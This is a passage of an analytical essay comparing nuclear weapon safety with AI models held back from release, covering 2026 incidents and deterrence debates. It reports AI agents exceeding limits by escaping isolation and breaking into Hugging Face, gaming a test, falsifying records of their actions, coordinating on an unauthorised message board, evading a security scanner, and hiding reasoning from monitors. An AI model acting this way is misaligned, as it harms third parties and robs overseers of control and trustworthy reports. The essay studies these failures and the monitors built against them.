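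Many specialists think the danger from the warheads themselves is now small. In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of American nuclear policy, helped to organise a workshop for officials, weapon designers, outside scientists and people from campaign groups. In general the participants "were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads". According to Weaver, they worried more about cost, command and control, and new threats such as cyber attacks.

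Mello estimated very roughly that a person's risk of dying in a nuclear weapon accident is one-millionth of the risk from other accidents. The estimate is a fair reply to anyone who suggests that nuclear weapon accidents are a major everyday danger. But any such average depends on the chance of a nuclear explosion that might kill hundreds of thousands of people at once, and nobody can measure that chance, so the estimate doesn't settle how much to worry about an explosion.

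### When extra safeguards make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure. Engineers call this kind of duplication **redundancy**, and he gave three reasons why it can backfire.

One is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. Each extra guard is another person with access. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a force of 100 has a nearly 10 percent chance of including at least one who would.

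The next is "social shirking", in which people become less careful because they expect others to do the checking. Suppose a single inspector misses 1 percent of errors. If a second inspector joins and each relies on the other enough to miss 15 percent, both will miss 2.25 percent of errors, even if their lapses are unrelated. The crews who let six nuclear warheads leave Minot Air Force Base in 2007 seem to have trusted one another's checks like this.

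The last mechanism is overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take more risks, which can cancel out the protection. Brewer, who gives the same three mechanisms in his advice to weapon engineers, mentions reckless driving in safer cars. A wish to survive a surprise attack explains airborne alert well enough, so there is no need to suppose that the safety switches made commanders more willing to fly armed bombers.

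In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but it can't show how often the mechanism occurs at real sites.

Sagan's argument doesn't mean backups are generally harmful. In June 1980, NORAD's own screens exposed a false attack warning because they received their data separately. Extra safeguards work best when they differ from the existing ones and the people running them don't relax because someone else is also checking.

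### Near misses as evidence

A near miss is more informative than a bare count of accidents without a detonation because it shows how far an accident got before something stopped it. Analysts can split the chance of a detonation into the chance that an accident defeats every safeguard but one and the chance that the last safeguard then fails.

At Goldsboro in 1961, only the arm/safe switch kept one of the two bombs from firing. If this was the only accident of the 32 to get so far, about 3 percent of accidents reached the last safeguard. The chance of a detonation per accident was then about one in 3,200 if the switch failed once in 100 such cases, or one in 32,000 if it failed once in 1,000. Both figures are rough, since they depend on a single case and a guess about the switch. But they are far above one in a million, which suggests that bombs of that generation fell well short of the later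 standard.

People disagree about near misses mostly because they assume different things about the last safeguard. Defenders of the Goldsboro design count the switch as a success. Critics reply that such switches had operated by mistake about thirty times, so it is weak evidence of safety that this one held.

Physicist Richard Feynman made a similar point after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. NASA had taken comfort from earlier flights that survived the same fault. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next, and argued that past success doesn't guarantee future success unless engineers completely understand the danger. By this test, a strong link that stays open in a fire is good evidence of sound design if engineers know why it stayed open and have repeated the result in tests. If a bomb survived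 only by luck, because two wires happened not to touch, its survival is not evidence of sound design.

This test is much harder to apply to people. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who said the chance of a missile launch without the president's authority was "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and William Perry thought luck was a large part of the reason there had been no nuclear war. Rowan observes that in every known close call somebody decided against launching, sometimes in breach of the rules. Good training and selection may explain this, but nobody can test that explanation by rerunning the Soviet alarm of 1983 with a different officer on duty.

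The number of near misses depends on how they are defined. Borrie reproduces a list of 13 "incidents of near nuclear use" compiled by Chatham House, a British research institute. Five began with a false warning, and another five were wholly or partly cases of conflict escalating, including the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999. None of the 13 was an accident with a weapon, so counting them all as narrow escapes would overstate the danger from accidents. Even if all 13 were equally dangerous, the absence of nuclear use would show only that each probably had less than a 21 percent chance of leading to it.

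The number of near-miss reports also depends on how willing people are to make them. A rise may mean staff have become more open, and a base that punishes people for reporting mistakes can have few or no reports despite poor safety. Near misses are therefore most useful where investigators publish the details.

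## Held-back AI models and what has gone wrong with them

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, both disclosed accidents with AI models that they had not released to the public. The companies had withheld these models for safety or had built them only for research. Neither presented them as a deterrent. What can go wrong with a held-back model depends mainly on who can run it:

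| State of the model | Who can run it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored, not running | Nobody | Diversion: someone copies the file |
| In use inside the company | Staff and automated tests | Accident: the model does harm that nobody asked for |
| Open to selected outsiders | Partner organisations and their contractors | Diversion: unauthorised people get access and misuse the model |

The risks add up from one row to the next. If partners can use a model, the company normally runs it internally too, and a thief could still copy its weights.

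The middle row, internal use, has no equivalent among stored weapons and is closer to airborne alert. A warhead in a bunker does nothing between inspections, while a model in internal use writes code, runs commands and may work for days with little supervision. Developers call such a model an **agent**. Keeping it from the public limits how many people could misuse it, but does not stop it from causing harm while it works for its owner.

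### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, and restricted it to what it called a "gated research preview". About 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, received access through a programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would give them up to $100 million in free use. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the first it had published for a model it was not selling generally.

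Unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private online chat group that collects information about unreleased models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information leaked from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

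The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The users reportedly asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they did this to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. If so, the company's monitoring limited how they used the model even after its access controls had failed.

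Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the intrusion from journalists. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had tried the model's offensive abilities.

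David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said China must already have got in. He gave no evidence for this, but it is reasonable to assume a state intelligence service could get in if a chat group could.

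No one has reported that the users copied the weights. They could run the model only where Anthropic or its contractor hosted it, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew who they were. The NSA could not cut off access to EternalBlue after it leaked. Misused access is therefore easier to correct than a stolen file, if the owner notices the misuse.

### OpenAI's internal pause

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this persistence led to trouble, because the model often kept looking for a way round restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

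In one case, staff told the model, which was working on a public research challenge, to post its results only to an internal chat. The challenge's instructions asked entrants to publish their results on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then published its results there. The information was harmless. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry but could not take the information back, because other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited the method, including one from an Anthropic model.

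In another case, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing. It said in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning that it was evading the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and OpenAI's controls mostly checked steps individually.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far and can halt the agent. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of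 these missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. This is moderately good evidence that the repairs helped, though OpenAI judged the results itself and the replay was small. It also covered only staff's everyday use of this model. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to an attack on another company.

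### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had set the agents ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

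OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible to the public, and only a few staff used it for research. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July the company referred to a "pre-release" model, a term that wrongly suggested that OpenAI planned to release it to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, was also involved, but with fewer safeguards than the public version.

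*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. It was written by three outside researchers, two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal model.

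The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

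### Why the agents attacked

Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of those were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden text, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this check, and less to find answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

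Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI trains its models partly by **reinforcement learning**, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when it succeeds. During one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and the training rewarded some of this. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI thinks this developed from training in which it deliberately let agents work together.

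OpenAI saw signs of trouble for weeks before the attack, and more in the days after it:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Security leaders still did not grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
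| 4–5 July | An internal service that agents had taken over and overloaded | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity on its own systems | Investigated, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

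Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. Its security staff investigated the alarms of late June and early July, but testing resumed before the company understood the significance of agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Similarly, at the Y-12 uranium store, nobody had worked out what a series of separate faults meant together.

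### Testing without safeguards

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure everything the models could do. It had also left out monitoring that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it already used on much of its other internal work. OpenAI calculated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

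Both figures come from tests OpenAI ran after the event, using monitors it had refined with hindsight, so the real effect in July might have been smaller. But even a tenfold reduction would mean that customers were using a much better guarded version of the technology than the company's own testers were.

Some of this risk is hard to avoid. Sandia's engineers take the nuclear components out of a warhead before they drop or burn it in a test, but nobody can take out a model's hacking ability, because that is what the test measures. The protection has to come from isolating the model and from people or programs watching the test. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

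Having many agents provided little protection either. They were copies of two models and tended to behave alike, so whatever made one misbehave was likely to affect many others, a form of common-cause failure. Among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they were too few to make much difference.

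Hugging Face knew from the start that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. A foreign government hit by the same attack might have been slower to believe that, and might have responded before it knew who was responsible. An accident with a held-back model could therefore lead to inadvertent escalation.

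### How far to trust the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment except about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information from their report. The researchers said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in had influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

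The records were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the records, though the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

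Despite this, the numbers of agents and messages are probably about right, since they are based on stored data and agree with OpenAI's own account. The explanation of what motivated the agents is less certain. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate.

### Locking the model away

After the attack, OpenAI moved the internal model from the second row of the first table to the first row. By 23 July it had reported that it had shut down all use of the model and closely related models. On 29 July it found another version still running, with only a few users. The company moved copies of the weights from their original locations to restricted storage and encrypted them.

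The version that OpenAI overlooked shows that even an owner acting in good faith can lose track of its models. A developer saves many versions during training, each roughly as capable as the final one. People lost track even of warheads at Minot, though each warhead has a serial number and a place in a bunker.

Locking a dangerous model away is the safest way to keep it, but it also makes it hardest to find out why the model was dangerous. Once this model was locked away, Wijk and colleagues could not run it to see whether it would behave the same way again, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

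### More break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into outside systems, which belonged to three organisations in total. The models included Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and one that Anthropic used only internally. All six runs took place in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing company.

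Six cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. As with nuclear weapons, small risks add up, and a million such runs would produce about 40 break-ins at the same rate. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs involved the same organisation and so were probably not independent.

Better isolation may not be enough to prevent further cases. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who doubted that security controls alone would prevent them as agents became more capable. Less than a month after OpenAI published its plans for stronger isolation, one of its research models broke through its network restrictions. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained the pause on 18 November and said it now requires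 its leading models' training environments to be cut off from the internet. Some of the improvements it had announced in August were still under way in September, so the incident doesn't show that the full set had failed.

### The staff concerns of November 2026

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), is based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put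 profits first.

Both companies were reportedly discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also describes the possibility of letting outsiders use them only through products for particular kinds of work, such as science or mathematics. unwire.hk notes that these discussions are not a decision by either company.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

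Mills's article contains no test results, failure rates or comparisons between models, so readers cannot tell how often the models escape control or how serious the failures are. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a journalist than their unworried colleagues. Still, two dozen sources is a large number, and their accounts of models cheating for rewards fit what OpenAI itself published in August.

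Their most troubling claim is that the most advanced models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. In July the agents had written openly about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which is why OpenAI could say that a monitor reading the reasoning would have caught them. If newer models do hide it, the safeguard OpenAI has relied on most since the attack will work less well. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

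### Whether to hold models back

The main argument for withholding a model is that it gives people time to fix the flaws the model could exploit. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Tom's Hardware objects that older models can find many of the same flaws, though they take longer.

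The delay also gives the developer time to build safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with protections against its use for hacking or sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this came soon after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. In the meantime, far fewer people had been able to misuse Mythos than if it had been public, even counting the chat group.

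How long such a delay remains useful depends on other developers. OpenAI expects that many of their models, including some that anyone can download, will soon be able to do what its own agents did in July. Withholding one company's model can't prevent attacks of this kind for long, and is most useful when others use the time to repair their systems.

Critics can point out that withholding a model leaves outsiders few ways to check the developer's claims. According to The Decoder, METR argues that proper investigators would have to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A company can allow this without releasing a model, as OpenAI did in part, but it then chooses who investigates and what they see. Anthropic gave the public a good deal of information in its 244 pages on Mythos, but few readers could repeat the tests. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's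 competitor OpenAI, dismissed its promotion of the model as "fear-based marketing", and most people had no way to check whether he was right.

Withholding a model also keeps it from many of the people who have to defend themselves. Project Glasswing began with about 40 companies, most of which could probably have afforded good security anyway. Lindner thought AI-assisted attacks would hit smaller firms hardest because they might not be able to keep up. Smaller firms benefit when a partner repairs a program they use, as everyone with an updated copy of Firefox did. But they cannot use the model to examine their own systems, and software that no partner is responsible for may stay unrepaired.

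The evidence from 2026 that withholding models prevents misuse is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, during a test without the safeguards the company had built for customers. If companies respond to the employees' concerns by keeping their strongest models internal and using them as before, the public will be safer from criminals who would otherwise use those models, but no safer from accidents the models cause.

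OpenAI favours starting with a small group of users, watching closely, and pausing when something goes wrong. This worked with its mathematical model, whose failures earlier tests had not revealed. But the approach depends on somebody being willing to stop the work. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alarm, traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test and let the test continue.

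## Whether a held-back AI model can deter

A government with access to a model that finds and exploits software flaws could threaten a rival's power grid, banks or military networks. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld such models to prevent misuse, but a state might value one as a reserve. To deter a rival, the model would have to meet the same conditions as a nuclear force. The rival must know about it, believe that its owner would use it, and be unable to remove it first.

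The first condition is the easiest to meet. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, so every government knows roughly how capable it is. But nobody can estimate how much damage a model would do until somebody uses it against real networks, whereas a rival that counts missiles can estimate how many cities it might lose.

States hack one another constantly, so a threat to use the model for spying or minor disruption is believable. A threat to cripple a country is less believable, because the victim might retaliate with something much worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Such a threat is also hard to judge because there is little precedent. *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, ChinaTalk's interview with the former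 Meta security specialist Joshua Saxe, observes that the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s has not happened.

The owner of a held-back model can keep copies of the weights in several places, so no first strike could be sure of destroying them all. Extra copies also give thieves more places to try, so the always/never dilemma applies here too. Running the model takes data centres, which are easier to hit. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Iranian missiles struck Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. But a rival has a simpler way to remove the threat, which is to repair its own software or disconnect its most important systems.

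### Showing a capability without losing it

A state can parade a missile and still fire it later, but a rival that sees a working exploit can repair the flaw. If the state shows nothing, the rival may not believe the threat.

A model eases this conflict because it can find new flaws after its owner has disclosed some. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox showed what Mythos could do and made those flaws useless to attackers, but the model remained as capable as before. Its owner could therefore prove its ability by disclosing flaws that have already been repaired, and keep the rest secret.

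But there are only so many flaws, and the people with access to Mythos have been using them up. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June 2026. Programmers may add new flaws as fast as others repair old ones, but they can also use models to check new code before releasing it.

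Rivals often run the same software, so a state that finds a flaw has to choose between keeping it secret and repairing it. In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, says that if the United States exploits something in an adversary's network, "we're going to have to be able to defend against it" at home. The NSA apparently had this problem. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) says the agency reportedly found several flaws in its own systems while testing Mythos.

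### What is known of government use

In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026) attributes the newspaper's report to anonymous sources and adds that Axios reported in April that the agency was using the model. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

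Other outlets repeated the story but differed on what the agency was doing. Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for hacking, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described offensive use as under way. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote only that the agency had "begun exploring" it. All of them drew on the same Financial Times report, so they don't corroborate one another. Nobody has confirmed that the NSA used Mythos in a live attack, or that Anthropic's engineers took part in one.

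The agency's access was also insecure. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The NSA was exempt from the resulting ban, according to The Decoder. But on 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer model. A government would be unlikely to base its deterrence on a weapon it could lose in a dispute with the supplier. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models. Having several suppliers would make the agency less dependent on any one of them.

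The US Army has been more open. In October 2026 the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that his staff were using AI agents on missions to secure, defend or "attack the network", and that people checked all the work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) does not say which models the agents run on.

None of this amounts to a policy of deterrence, and no government or AI developer appears to have said publicly that it holds a model to deter a rival. A January 2026 Pentagon memo, quoted in Singh (2026), *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, refers to an "AI arms race" and to maintaining "overmatch", but staying ahead of a rival is a different aim from deterring one. OpenAI describes its purpose as defence. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's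 window", a brief period in which people who protect networks can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools.

Another of the Financial Times' unnamed sources, a person close to Anthropic, came closest to making a deterrence argument. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* quotes this person as saying that offensive capabilities are needed to strengthen cyber defence because America's adversaries could build similar tools. That could mean deterrence or learning how an attacker would use such a model. The NSA's silence suggests spying more than deterrence. Vague threats can deter, but a state that wants to deter a rival normally gives it some hint of what to fear.

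### How long the advantage lasts

A flaw-finding model loses much of its value as a threat once the rival has an equally good one, because the rival can use its own to find and repair the same flaws. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, remains dangerous for decades whether or not the rival has warheads too.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long a rival needs to catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and Semafor puts it at less than a year. A state that can run and adapt open models may also have better unreleased models of its own, so for such a state these figures are closer to a maximum than an average. Saxe expects states to retrain open models into powerful cyber weapons.

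A simple calculation can compare this short advantage with the danger of holding the model. If one month of full advantage is worth one unit, and the advantage shrinks steadily to nothing as others catch up, a four-month lead is worth two units in total. If each month also brings a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident or theft, and either would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from holding the model is 0.2 units a month, or about 2.4 over a year.

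| Lead over rivals | Value of the lead | Expected harm over a year | Net result of holding for a year | When to stop holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | After 3.2 months |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 2.4 | +1.1 | After 5.6 months |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 2.4 | +3.6 | After 9.6 months |

The last column shows when the remaining advantage falls below 0.2 units a month, after which each further month does more harm than good. If the risk were 1 in 250 a month, the expected harm would double to 4.8 units, and holding the model back for a year would do more good than harm only with the 12-month lead.

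The figures for risk and harm in this example are invented, and nobody has measured either well. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of keeping the model, such as spying or repairing software. It treats the harm as constant, although a stolen copy does less damage once anyone can download something similar. But an accident like the attack on Hugging Face can be just as harmful after others have similar models. The example still shows why an owner should decide in advance when to stop holding a model.

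The owner would have to replace the model every few months to keep the advantage. Each replacement would be more capable than the last, and the owner would have little time to learn how it fails, whereas nuclear engineers had decades to find the faults in an unchanged warhead.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Another proposal would use deterrence to stop a rival from building the most powerful models at all. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They called it **mutual assured AI malfunction**, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The argument runs as follows:

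1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might develop weapons that let it dominate all others, or might lose control of the system. Either would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals therefore watch its AI projects, by spying and perhaps later through agreed inspections.
3. They threaten to act if a project crosses a line. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.
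4. If it does, they sabotage the project in rising steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the last resort, physical attacks on data centres.
5. Since each side expects this, each avoids the line or accepts inspections.

A threat to damage a rival's AI project depends on the project being easy to damage but, unlike a held-back model, not on having the most advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are easy to damage, because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most developers have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on fragile chains of companies.

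#### Seeing what the rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states could easily misjudge each other's progress. American officials might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order an attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough, because spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American counterparts. Closer monitoring also increases the risk of theft, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

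Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want states to reduce the danger through inspections and checks on where chips are. MIRI, an institute that would prefer to prevent advanced AI development altogether, calls this circular in its critique *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't tell when to carry out the threat until it has inspections.

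Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the problem would exist anyway. But states that have prepared to attack on uncertain evidence are more likely to attack by mistake than states that haven't, unless the inspections actually take place.

#### Deciding where the line is

MIRI also objects that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and its share of the work can grow smoothly until people do almost none of it. Other critics fear that the last stage could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. As an example, they point out that the United States has never said precisely what would trigger retaliation, yet no one has taken down its power grid by cyberattack.

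The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone can see a blackout, and the country that caused it knows what it did. A laboratory that lets AI do a little more of its research each month may not think it has crossed a line.

#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can restore one from before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 percent of those it could have. In practice exercises that the critique's writer attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. These exercises show what the players thought plausible, so they are weak evidence about what real attacks would achieve.

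The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related doubt in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. This answer concedes a good deal, because it defends sabotage only as a way to slow a race, not to prevent one.

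#### Striking early, and nuclear war

If each side believes the other will attack as soon as it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral. Missile silos create the same pressure in a nuclear crisis. Leaders facing a missile warning have minutes, but they might have weeks to check a suspected AI project, unless progress is as sudden as some critics fear.

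Attacks on computers could also lead to attacks with missiles. If a state protects its projects well enough against hacking, physical force may be the only threat left. In a report described by TechRadar, Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, considers this sequence. He would begin with infiltration and cyberattacks against a Chinese project, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, other states would have much less reason to attack to stop it from winning.

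The defenders mainly answer that the escalation ladder would let each side show how seriously it takes a project before anyone uses force. They also argue that without such arrangements, a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of stopping its rivals.

Neither side in this debate says much about accidents. A state that threatens sabotage must keep the tools for it in reserve, and these carry the same risks as other reserved capabilities. Someone could steal them, as happened with EternalBlue, or they could spread beyond their target, as NotPetya did. If an AI agent broke out of a test and damaged another country's data centre, the accident would look much like a deliberate first step on the escalation ladder.

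### How far the nuclear comparison holds

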